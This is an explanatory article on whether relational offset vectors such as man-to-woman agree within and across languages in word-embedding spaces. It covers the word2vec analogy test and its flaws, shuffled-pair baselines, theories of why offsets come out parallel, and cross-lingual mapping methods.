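# Relational offset vectors such as man-to-woman across languages in multilingual embedding spaces

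## What an offset vector is, and what it means for languages to share one

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word in a computer model of language. The vector marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and words with similar meanings usually lie near one another. An offset vector is the difference between two such points. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", number by number, gives the offset from "man" to "woman". Since 2013 researchers have studied whether such offsets represent relations. Once models began to hold dozens of languages in a single space, researchers could also ask whether the offset from "man" to "woman" points the same way in English as in a language with no historical connection to English.

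### Word vectors and the angle between them

Embeddings are based on the observation that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with counts from Wikipedia of how often a word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer". The three counts for each word form a crude embedding of it. They are 442, 8 and 2 for "cherry"; 5, 1,683 and 1,670 for "digital"; and 5, 3,982 and 3,325 for "information".

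The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here v · w is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |v| is the length of v. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so frequent words don't score higher just because their counts are larger. In the example, the cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and the cosine of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018.

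Modern embeddings replace the counts with some 50 to 1,000 numbers that have no individual meaning. Word2vec, a software package from 2013, trains a classifier to predict whether two words occur near each other, then uses the classifier's weights as the word vectors. These embeddings are static, meaning each word has the same vector in every sentence. Later models such as BERT produce contextual embeddings, in which "bark" has one vector in a sentence about trees and another in a sentence about dogs.

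Cosine similarity can be computed between offsets just as it can between word vectors. If the offset from "man" to "woman" and the offset from "king" to "queen" have a cosine near 1, they point in nearly the same direction, wherever in the space they start.

An offset contains every difference between two vectors, which is usually more than the relation a researcher has in mind. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) lists "man" and "person" among the concept pairs that at least three language families express with a single word. In a language with one word for both, the offset from that word to "woman" is partly an offset from "person" to "woman", so there is no reason to expect it to match the English offset exactly. *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (Karidi, Grossman and Abend, 2024) treats it as an open question whether even English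 "green" and French "vert" mean the same thing.

### How several languages come to lie in one space

A multilingual embedding space is one vector space that holds the words of several languages. Researchers build such spaces in quite different ways, and the method affects what a match between offsets can prove.

The oldest way to build a multilingual space is to train a separate space for each language and then join them with a mapping. *A Survey Of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (Ruder et al., 2017) describes choosing one language's space as the pivot, then using a bilingual dictionary for each other language to fit a function that moves its words as close as possible to their translations. Before the mapping, the offsets of two languages are not comparable, because each training run sets its axes arbitrarily.

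The mapping is often affine, which means that it multiplies a vector x by a matrix M and then adds a fixed vector b. Apply it to two words and subtract, and b disappears:

(Mx₁ + b) − (Mx₂ + b) = M(x₁ − x₂)

So two word pairs with equal offsets before the mapping also have equal offsets after it. Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, also proved the converse, that a mapping that preserves every such equality must be affine. Such a mapping may not exist between the embedding spaces of real languages. According to *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2019), earlier work had shown that separately trained spaces do not in general have the same shape, and that the fit depends on the languages, the texts and the training settings. Karidi and colleagues add that the best mapping for a whole vocabulary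 may distort a small group of words in order to fit larger groups better. Comparing offsets after the mapping can also be circular, because if the dictionary used to fit it contains both "man" and "woman", the fitting itself pulls the two languages' man-to-woman offsets together.

A translation encoder that handles many languages needs no mapping between them. In NLLB-200, which Meta built to translate between 200 languages, one encoder turns a sentence in any of them into vectors, and a decoder turns those vectors into a sentence in the target language. The decoder has to produce much the same French sentence from a Hausa source as from a Korean one, so training rewards similar vectors for similar meanings.

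Multilingual language models develop some agreement between languages as a by-product of learning to predict words in text from many languages, without any translation task. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R predict hidden words, while the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families predict the next word. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, note that most of the research concerns models that only encode text, with much less on the next-word predictors now in general use. They also argue that a good model needs a balance of language-neutral and language-specific information, so perfect overlap between languages is not the obvious goal.

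In encoders and language models, a word has a different vector in every sentence and at every layer, so the experimenter has to pick a sentence and a layer. If the model splits the word into several pieces, the experimenter also has to decide how to combine their vectors. Two studies of the man-to-woman offset in the same model may therefore measure different things.

### Three questions about offsets

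People who write that languages "share" the man-to-woman offset may mean any of the following.

- Does one word pair have the same offset in many languages? The measure for this is **offset consistency**. Take the offset from "man" to "woman" in each language and average these offsets over all languages to get the centroid offset. Then take the cosine between each language's own offset and the centroid offset, and average the cosines.
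- Do different word pairs with the same relation have parallel offsets within one language? Man/woman and king/queen in English are the standard case. This is **relation regularity**.
- Does an offset from one pair in one language fit a different pair in another language? One would take the English offset from "man" to "woman", add it to the Spanish word for "king" and check whether the result lies near the Spanish word for "queen".

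Offset consistency scores are higher than one might expect, because the measure compares each language's offset with an average rather than with another language's offset. When all the offsets have the same length, the score equals the square root of the average cosine over all pairs of languages (counting each language with itself), so a consistency of 0.84 means an average cosine of about 0.7. With only two languages, offsets at right angles to each other still score 0.71. The score for mutually perpendicular offsets falls as the number of languages grows, and is below 0.09 for 135 languages.

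Offset consistency and relation regularity can each be perfect when the other is absent. If every translation lands on exactly the same point, offset consistency is perfect for every pair of words, but the offset from "man" to "woman" may have nothing to do with the offset from "king" to "queen" in any of the languages. If gender offsets are parallel within each language but each language's space has been rotated at random, relation regularity is perfect and offset consistency is close to zero. Separately trained spaces are roughly in this second situation before they are mapped together.

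For an offset to carry over to a different word pair in another language, it must be somewhat similar both across languages and across word pairs, and the differences can add up. A cosine of 0.84 corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees. If the offset's direction changes by that much between languages and again between word pairs, the two offsets can end up 66 degrees apart, which is a cosine of about 0.4.

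### An example in two dimensions

The coordinates below are invented. The last two columns show each language's coordinates after subtracting that language's mean, computed from these two words alone.

| | English | Other language | English, centred | Other language, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | (2, 1) | (7, 0) | (0, −1) | (−0.1, −1) |
| woman | (2, 3) | (7.2, 2) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
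| offset | (0, 2) | (0.2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.2, 2) |

The two offsets, (0, 2) and (0.2, 2), have a cosine of 0.995, so they are almost parallel. But the two words for "man" are 5.1 units apart and the two words for "woman" are 5.3 apart, while "man" and "woman" within either language are only about 2 apart. The nearest neighbour of English "woman" is therefore English "man". Word alignment, the closeness of translation equivalents, is poor in this space even though the offsets are nearly the same.

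Subtracting each language's mean brings every word to within 0.1 of its translation and leaves both offsets exactly as they were. The reason is general. If s is any vector that all the words of a language have in common, then

(woman − s) − (man − s) = woman − man

A language shift is a vector common to all of a language's words. Centring removes this shift, which can greatly improve word alignment, but it cannot change offset consistency because the shift cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from another's. Only a change that moves words differently, such as rotating or stretching the space, can affect offset consistency.

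Real models do seem to have something like a language shift. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický and colleagues (2020) proposed that a sentence vector in mBERT is a language-specific part plus a language-neutral part. They estimated the language-specific part by averaging the vectors of many sentences in that language. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested the idea by moving a model's internal vectors by the difference between two languages' means and projecting them onto the target language's region of the space. The share of predicted word pieces in the target language rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%. This is a strong effect for such simple arithmetic, although the projection accounts for part of it. Subtracting language means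 is still a common baseline, and *SHIFT* (2026) compares it with other methods for multilingual search.

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) formalized this picture in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*. In their construction, each word's vector consists of a concept part, identical in all languages, and a separate block of coordinates that depends only on the language. They proved that the number of extra dimensions needed for the language block grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and that 30 are enough for 7,000 languages. Each word also lies closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept.

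In their construction, subtracting the vectors of two words in the same language removes the language block and leaves the difference between the two concept parts, which is the same in every language. Offset consistency is therefore exactly 1 for every pair of words in the vocabulary, whether or not any relation connects them, and the proof does not require the man-to-woman offset to be parallel to the king-to-queen offset. Actual models fall short of this ideal because each word in each language also has its own perturbation, a remainder that neither the concept nor the language accounts for, and subtraction does not cancel these perturbations.

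### Why raw cosines run high

A cosine of 0.8 between two word vectors may not mean they are unusually similar, because the vectors of many models lie in a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have a cosine of about 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that random words in GPT-2 had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

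The toy example shows how this happens. Adding the vector (20, 20) to all four words raises the six cosines between them from a range of 0.55 to 0.98 to above 0.985, although no word has moved relative to any other. The cosines rise because the cluster is now far from the origin, so all four words lie in nearly the same direction from it. In *IsoScore*, Rudman and colleagues (2021) made the same point about real measurements, noting that the average cosine of random words depends heavily on the mean of the data and drops to about 0 when that mean is subtracted, however unevenly the points are spread.

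Current models still show the effect, and it varies by language. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, measured nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on 30 languages. In the last layer of all nine models, languages with less text available had higher average cosines. The rank correlation between the amount of text and the average cosine was −0.95 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only −0.25 in the largest Gemma. Raw cosines between Wolof words are therefore not directly comparable with those between English words.

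Offsets avoid part of this problem because the mean that raises raw cosines is common to both words and cancels along with the language shift. The uneven spread remains. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites work that traces much of the trouble to a few "rogue" dimensions whose oversized values dominate the cosine. Two offsets that agree on those dimensions could have a high cosine even if they differ on the several hundred others.

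Mathewson measured offset consistency for 22 word pairs in NLLB-200 across 135 languages and reported an average of 0.84, "suggesting that second-order relational structure is preserved" across very different languages. "Second-order" refers to the relations between words rather than the positions of the words themselves. On this reading, when the offset from "man" to "woman" points the same way in 135 languages, the model represents the relation between those words in a form that the languages share.

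## The word2vec analogy test in one language

The word analogy test of 2013 popularized the idea that a relation between words is a direction in space. The test concerns relation regularity (parallel offsets for different word pairs) within a single language, but it measures this poorly. The reasons matter for most later attempts to find relations in vectors, in one language or in many.

### How the test works

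Mikolov, Yih and Zweig introduced the test in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). Each question gives three words and has one correct answer, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Here a and a′ are the first pair (man, woman), b is the third word (king) and b′ is the answer (queen). The procedure has three steps.

1. Subtract to get the offset of the first pair, a′ − a.
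2. Add this offset to the third word, which gives the point b + a′ − a.
3. Search the whole vocabulary, except for a, a′ and b, for the word x with the highest cos(x, b + a′ − a).

The answer counts as correct only if x is exactly b′. The third step leaves out the three input words, which matters a great deal.

The first test used vectors from a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of language model, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. The questions tested grammatical forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs. The best vectors, with 1,600 numbers per word, were 39.6% accurate overall, ranging from 23.9% on adjectives to 62.2% on verbs. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses word counts, reached 16.5% at most. Random guessing would score a small fraction of 1%.

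In the same year, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) presented word2vec along with a larger test of 8,869 "semantic" and 10,675 "syntactic" questions. The semantic questions covered capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and man-woman pairs such as brother/sister. The team listed word pairs by hand and then combined them, so 68 cities produced about 2,500 questions. Gender accounts for 506 of the 19,544 questions, or 2.6%, according to the breakdown in Linzen (2016), *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. Matching each of 23 word pairs with every other gives 506 questions. A model that got all the gender questions wrong would lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy.

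In early runs with one version of word2vec, accuracy rose from 13.4%, with 50 numbers per word and 24 million words of training text, to 50.4%, with 600 numbers per word and 783 million words. By 2017, published scores on this test ranged from 40% to 75% (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017, *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*). Current language models complete analogies directly from a written prompt, and the old test is now of interest for what its scores measured.

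### Correct answers without parallel offsets

The search in step 3 requires only that b′ be closer to the target point than any other permitted word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out what contributes to that closeness. Write o for the offset of the first pair and p for the offset of the second, so that b′ = b + p. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is

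b′ · (b + o) = b · b′ + o · p + o · b

Only the middle term depends on whether the two offsets are parallel. The first term is the similarity of "king" and "queen", and the last does not involve the answer. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the first term was large, while the middle term was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the first.

If b and b′ are close enough, the offset hardly matters. Linzen's example is "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" In a space with made-up coordinates, debug is at (2, 8), debugging at (3, 8), scream at (8, 2), screaming at (8, 3) and whisper at (7, 5). The offset from "debug" to "debugging" is (1, 0) and the offset from "scream" to "screaming" is (0, 1). These offsets are at right angles, so this space has no consistent direction for "-ing". The table gives the cosine of each candidate word with three search points.

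| Search point | scream | screaming | whisper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| scream plus the debug offset, (9, 2) | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.920 |
| scream alone, (8, 2) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| scream minus the debug offset, (7, 2) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.942 |

"Scream" is the nearest word in every row, but the procedure excludes it, so it always returns the correct answer, "screaming". Ignoring the first pair or reversing its offset gives the same answer.

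Linzen tried the same shortcuts on three sets of real word2vec vectors, which differed only in how many neighbouring words were used in training. With a window of five words on either side, the standard method answered 60% of the questions correctly. Returning the nearest neighbour of b got about 24%, and using a′ and b without a got about 31%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and adding the offset backwards still got 45%. A high score on plurals therefore shows little more than that "bananas" is close to "banana". The offset does contribute in most categories, though, because the standard method beat the shortcuts there.

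The vectors also ranked differently by their margin over the shortcuts than by raw accuracy. The set with the narrowest window had the lowest accuracy, 53%, but the largest lead over the nearest-neighbour shortcut, 42 points. The other two sets scored 60% and 58%, with leads of 36 and 33 points. Choosing vectors by accuracy would therefore have ruled out the set with the best evidence for consistent offsets.

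Linzen also reversed the questions, so that "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" became "Greece is to Athens as Norway is to what?" Reversal changes only the offset's sign, so a test of parallel offsets should give the same score. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. The change in each category correlated at 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour shortcut's accuracy, so much of the difference came from how many other words lie near the answer.

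### What happens when the input words stay in

When Linzen allowed the input words as answers, the nearest word to the target point was b in 93% of cases and a′ in 5%. In king minus man plus woman, b is "king" and a′ is "woman", so the result is usually "king" unless the input words are excluded. Linzen points out that people solving an analogy would also rule out the input words. Even so, a rule built into the solver is not evidence about the geometry of the space.

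Rogers and colleagues got the same result on a harder set of questions and suggested that the offset is usually too small to move b to a different word. Fournier and colleagues disagreed, because they found the offsets to be about as long as the word vectors themselves. Their explanation is that the offsets are not parallel enough. If all word vectors have length 1, the target point is closer to b′ than to b only when

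o · p > 1 − cos(b, b′)

For two offsets of equal length, this condition holds exactly when the cosine between them is above 0.5. Average cosines in real word vectors are well below that, so the correct word can rank first only after the experimenter removes its main competitor.

The exclusion sometimes removes the correct answer too. If the question is "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the answer is "white", which is one of the inputs. Accuracy dropped unexpectedly among the most similar words, which Rogers and colleagues attributed to questions of this type.

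They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, or 98,000 questions. Their main result was that accuracy fell as the vectors of the words in a question got further apart, both for the offset method and for two alternative ways of solving analogies. With GloVe, another popular set of static vectors, the offset method scored 59% on inflections such as student/students, 26% on encyclopedic relations such as capitals, and 8% on derived words such as happy/happiness. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, still lists this dependence on closeness among the method's known problems.

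"Man" and "woman" are an easy case by this standard. Rogers and colleagues note that the two words combine with many of the same verbs, such as "sit", "sleep" and "drink". The test should therefore work fairly well on them whether or not gender has a direction of its own.

The result of an analogy question also depends on the first pair, not just on how close the answer is to the third word. Rogers and colleagues posed ten analogy questions with the answer "remarry", each with "marry" as the third word and a different first pair, such as acquire/reacquire or tell/retell. The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same in all ten questions, so only the first pair's offset could change the answer. Only apply/reapply led to "remarry". The other pairs led to words like "fiancée", "marries" and "marrying", which often scored a few hundredths higher in cosine similarity than "remarry". The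 offset for the prefix "re-" therefore varied from pair to pair, even though the relation is regular.

### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

A bad test doesn't show that the thing it was after is missing. Fournier and colleagues therefore measured the offsets directly, using two scores. The **offset concentration score** (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of all the word pairs in a relation:

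OCS = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ

Here N is the number of word pairs and each offset oᵢ has been scaled to length 1. A score of 1 means that all the offsets are parallel.

A positive OCS can easily arise just because the space separates countries from capitals, even if it doesn't represent which capital belongs to which country. If country names lie in one region of the space and capital cities in another, the offsets from France to Paris and from China to Beijing will be roughly parallel, but so will the offsets from France to London and from China to Ottawa, because all of them run from the country region to the city region.

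The **pairing consistency score** (PCS) corrects for this by using shuffled pairs as the baseline.

1. Take the 50 true pairs of a relation and compute the cosine between every two offsets, which gives 1,225 values.
2. Keep the first words in place and shuffle the second words so that no true pair remains. Compute the same 1,225 cosines for these pairs.
3. Measure how well the two sets of cosines separate, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than a randomly chosen cosine from the shuffled ones.
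4. Do this for 50 different shuffles and average the results.

In symbols, with O for the true offsets, O′ for a shuffled set and sim for the list of cosines within a set:

PCS = (1/50) · Σ AUC(sim(O), sim(O′))

A score of 0.5 means the true pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means the two sets separate perfectly. These are the results for the Google News word2vec vectors, averaged over the ten relations of each type.

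| Type of relation | Example | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | student/students | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | bake/baker | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | Athens/Greece | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | sofa/couch | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections clearly pass, and derived words pass to a lesser extent. Encyclopedic and lexicographic relations are only slightly above chance. The baseline is necessary because encyclopedic relations have a higher OCS than derived words, but nearly all of it remains after shuffling. Pairing the first words of one encyclopedic relation with the second words of another gave an even higher OCS, 0.260, although such pairs have no common relation. The score fell to zero only when both words were random.

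In BATS, gender (actor/actress) belongs to the encyclopedic group, along with capitals, animal sounds and the colours of things. The group's score of 0.559 is an average over all ten of its relations, so the score for gender alone could be much higher or lower.

The pattern was broadly similar in five other sets of word vectors, including the input vectors of BERT and GPT-2. Numberbatch, whose vectors are built partly from a database of general knowledge, had the highest PCS, reaching 0.924 on inflections against word2vec's 0.851. On the ordinary analogy test, however, Numberbatch scored 36.0% on inflections against word2vec's 68.6%.

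Fournier and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using the analogy test, but that word vectors do encode some linguistic relations as directions. Both conclusions seem right, though the second is modest. A PCS of 0.851 means that true pairs are reliably more parallel than shuffled ones, but the cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. In a follow-up, *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) described the directions as generally closer to orthogonal than to parallel.

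Comparing each offset with the average direction, as offset consistency does across languages, would make the weak agreement among these offsets look stronger. By a formula that Fournier and colleagues derived, an OCS of 0.295 among 50 pairs corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.56 with the average direction.

### Analogies made by people and by language models

In 1973, long before word2vec, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram as a theory of human reasoning. In this theory, concepts are points in a mental space, and a person solves an analogy by completing the parallelogram. The theory worked well on a small set of animal names. *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020) tested it on a much wider range of relations, using modern word vectors and more than 26,000 human answers.

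The parallelogram predicted people's most common answers fairly well, but a cruder rule did better on the full range of answers. For an analogy "A is to B as C is to what", this rule picks a word near C if A is closer to B than to C, and otherwise picks a word near B. Peterson and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar two relations are, and the ratings depended on which relation came first. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, so no version of the parallelogram based on cosine can reproduce this effect.

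Six years later, Griffiths also co-authored a paper defending the theory, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed that people may be bad at producing good analogies but still able to recognize them. The researchers gave the 846 problems from the earlier study to six language models and recruited 390 people to rate the human and model answers from 1 to 7 on how well the second pair matched the relation in the first.

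Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, by at most 0.18 points. This advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, so it came mostly from the many weak answers that people gave. Models did better relative to people on problems where their answers were more parallelogram-like in GloVe, measured by the cosine between B − A and D − C, where D is the answer (standardized coefficient 0.205). They did slightly worse relative to people when their answers were more similar to C (−0.097). Both effects persisted among the most frequent answers.

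Liu and colleagues then adjusted the GloVe vectors to make parallelograms more exact, without using word pairs from the test problems. After the adjustment, the parallelogram ranked 9.8% of human answers first in the whole vocabulary, up from 4.8%, and 13.0% of the models' answers, up from 6.3%.

Even after the adjustment, the correlation between the parallelogram's prediction and individual ratings was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Similarity to C also still ranked human answers better on average, 17,800 against 39,269. Liu and colleagues reply that a few extreme misses dominate that average and that the parallelogram does better near the top of the list, which seems fair. The results suggest that parallel offsets are part of what makes an analogy seem good to people, but they are much weaker evidence of how people come up with one.

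They also looked for parallelograms inside four of the language models. In GloVe, parallelogram alignment predicted the ratings with a coefficient of 0.193. In the models' own vectors for single words, the coefficient was 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three. Using the vectors that the words had inside the full analogy weakened the prediction further. Language models can evidently complete analogies well without much of this geometry in their word vectors. Word vectors could also pass the word2vec analogy test without parallel offsets.

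### Why offsets are parallel at all

Nobody trains word2vec on analogies, so even partly parallel offsets need explaining. Most explanations start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Here P(i) is the probability of word i, and P(i, j) is the probability of finding i and j close together. In theory, one common version of word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximate the PMI. In practice the match is rougher. When Fournier and Dunbar reconstructed word2vec vectors from PMI for 10,000 words, the reconstructed vectors had an average correlation of 0.64 with the real ones.

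*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) links analogies to a variant of pointwise mutual information (PMI). It predicts that vector arithmetic works for a relation when all the relation's word pairs have about the same value of this variant. Analogies were less accurate when the values varied more (correlation −0.70). Fournier and Dunbar object that this account requires the four words of an analogy to lie in one plane, which is unlikely when the offsets are so far from parallel.

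Allen and Hospedales, also in 2019, offered a different explanation, that "king" and "woman" together occur in the same contexts as "man" and "queen" together. Fournier and Dunbar tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word combinations the explanation requires occurred within five words of each other, yet vectors trained on the same text with the same window had normal analogy scores. Where the comparison was possible, they ranked all 100 million combinations of frequent words by how closely their contexts matched those of the first combination. The supposedly equivalent combination had an average rank in the millions for almost every relation.

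*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) models a word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, each with the value +1 or −1. In this model, each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others, so the probability of finding two words together is the chance level multiplied by one factor per attribute.

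In the simplest case, the factor is 1 + s when the two words have the same value of the attribute and 1 − s when they differ, where s is the attribute's strength. If s = 0.5 for gender, a masculine context word such as "beard" gets a factor of 1.5 next to "king" and 0.5 next to "queen", so it is three times as common near "king". The ratio is the same for "man" and "woman", because royalty contributes the same factor to both words in each pair. The difference in PMI is therefore log 3 for both pairs. Every other context word also gives the same difference for both pairs, either log 3 or −log 3 depending on its gender.

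The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. Korchinski and colleagues proved that word vectors built from this sum consist of a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute. Changing "female" from −1 to +1 then adds the same offset to any word's vector, so the parallelogram is exact.

Without the logarithm, terms appear that depend on combinations of attributes, and these break the parallelogram. The last column here is one such term.

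| | royal | female | royal × female |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| woman | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| king | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| queen | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| king − man + woman | +1 | +1 | −3 |

The vector king − man + woman matches "queen" on each separate attribute but gives −3 instead of +1 on their combination. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, vectors built from the logarithm solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios, as the model predicts.

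The model also explains why gender analogies still work almost as well after the co-occurrences between the two words of every gender pair, such as king with queen and man with woman, are deleted. In the model, those entries are a tiny part of the co-occurrence table, and the gender direction comes from how masculine and feminine words relate to everything else. The parallelograms also persist despite random noise and the removal of 85% of the words.

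Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model simplifies a great deal, since many words have several meanings and attributes can form hierarchies instead of being independent. The model also predicts exact parallelograms, whereas the measured cosines between offsets average 0.3 or less. It best fits relations that switch one attribute, which may be why inflections do so well in the shuffled-pair comparison. Synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" would differ in hardly any attribute, so the model gives no reason to expect synonym pairs to share a common offset.

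By the same argument, any other language in which gender affects neighbouring words in this independent way should develop its own gender offset. If two languages' embeddings are trained separately, though, their offsets would still point in unrelated directions.

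## Analogies between separately trained word-vector spaces

Comparing offsets from two separately trained spaces requires first mapping one space onto the other. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, found that a linear map works. They plotted the English and Spanish vectors for some numbers and animals, rotated the plots by hand, and saw that the words formed similar arrangements in both languages. If the arrangements match, a single matrix fitted to a few thousand known translations might also map the rest of the vocabulary.

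### Fitting a map from a small dictionary

Write xᵢ for the vector of a dictionary word in the source language and zᵢ for the vector of its translation. The method looks for the matrix W that minimizes the total squared distance between mapped words and their translations:

Σᵢ |Wxᵢ − zᵢ|²

To translate a new word x, one computes Wx and picks the target-language word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to Wx. Mikolov and colleagues fitted W on the 5,000 most frequent source words and their translations from Google Translate, then tested it on the next 1,000 words.

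With vectors trained on between 84 and 575 million words of text, the word nearest the mapped vector was the dictionary translation for 33% of English words into Spanish and 27% into Czech. Choosing the word with the most similar spelling was correct for 13% and 5%. With billions of words of training text, the English–Spanish figure rose to 53%, or 75% if the translation could be any of the five nearest words. The paper's headline figure of almost 90% is a top-five score for the roughly half of the test words whose mapped vectors were most similar to their nearest Spanish word. Accuracy was only 10% from English to Vietnamese and 24% from Vietnamese to English. The paper attributes the lower figure partly to the many synonyms in its Vietnamese vocabulary.

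Later researchers usually required W to be orthogonal, which means that it may rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. According to *Loss in Translation* (2018), the point of this restriction is to preserve the distances between words. It also simplifies the fitting. An orthogonal W doesn't change the length of x, so

|Wx − z|² = |x|² + |z|² − 2 (Wx · z)

Only the last term depends on W. Minimizing the distances is therefore the same as maximizing the sum of the dot products between mapped words and their translations. This problem, called orthogonal Procrustes, has an exact solution, which Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, give as

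W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ

The columns of X hold the vectors for the dictionary words, and the columns of Y hold the vectors for their translations. The decomposition splits YXᵀ into a rotation, a stretch (Σ) and another rotation, with reflections allowed. Dropping the stretch leaves the best orthogonal map.

### Effects of the map on offsets

An affine map keeps equal offsets equal, as shown earlier. It also keeps parallel offsets of different lengths parallel, unless W sends them to zero, because W(k · o) = k · Wo for any offset o and number k.

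A linear map keeps exactly parallel offsets parallel, but it can change the angle between offsets that are only roughly parallel. For example, the offsets (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but a matrix that triples the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. A map that stretches the space unevenly can therefore make a relation look much more or less regular than it was. An orthogonal map preserves every angle, so relations within a language are equally regular before and after mapping.

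### Analogy questions in two languages

Brychcín, Taylor and Svoboda (2018), in *Cross-lingual Word Analogies using Linear Transformations between Semantic Spaces*, wrote analogy questions whose two halves come from different languages, such as "king is to queen as hombre is to what?" To answer, one maps the English vectors into the Spanish space and then applies the usual offset method, which should give "mujer". These questions test whether the offset from a word pair in one language also fits a different pair in another.

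The languages were English, German, Spanish, Italian, Czech and Croatian. The 300-dimensional vectors came from fastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses the letter sequences inside words. The nine relations included capitals, currencies, plurals, past tenses and male-female family pairs such as son/daughter.

The team compared the least-squares map, the orthogonal map and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds successive pairs of directions, one in each space, along which the coordinates of dictionary words and their translations are most strongly correlated. All three maps used a dictionary of the 20,000 most frequent words. In the bilingual condition, the team mapped the source language directly onto the target language. In the multilingual condition, it mapped the other five languages onto English, so that all six shared one space. The table gives average accuracy in per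 cent.

| Map | One language, after mapping onto English | Two languages, direct map | Two languages, common space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.1 | – | – |
| Least squares | 41.3 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| Orthogonal | 51.1 | 41.2 | 38.2 |
| CCA | 48.1 | 43.1 | 36.0 |

As the algebra predicts, the orthogonal map left single-language accuracy at exactly 51.1%, while least squares cost ten points.

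Across two languages, the best direct map reached 43.1% and the best common space 38.2%. Several things besides differences in the relations between languages affect the drop from 51.1%, including the choice of map. With the same vectors and questions, accuracy on the German questions using English pairs was 41.3% with a direct map and 34.5% in the common space.

Within one language, the search excludes all three input words, but across languages it excludes only the third. In the example above, the search may therefore return "reina", the translation of "queen", which makes the cross-language questions harder. But the cross-language lists also include questions like "hombre is to mujer as man is to what?", where the second pair is just the translation of the first. These test only word alignment, but they make up only about 4% of the family questions.

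The nearest-neighbour shortcut also works here, because the third word and the answer are both in the target language. The accuracies for separate relations help show where this happens. Every column below uses the same English third words and answers, and only the language of the first pair changes.

| Language of the first pair | Family (male/female) | Capitals | Superlatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
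| English | 68.8 | 95.3 | 68.9 |
| Spanish | 70.6 | 93.8 | 4.6 |
| Italian | 65.4 | 93.6 | 5.9 |
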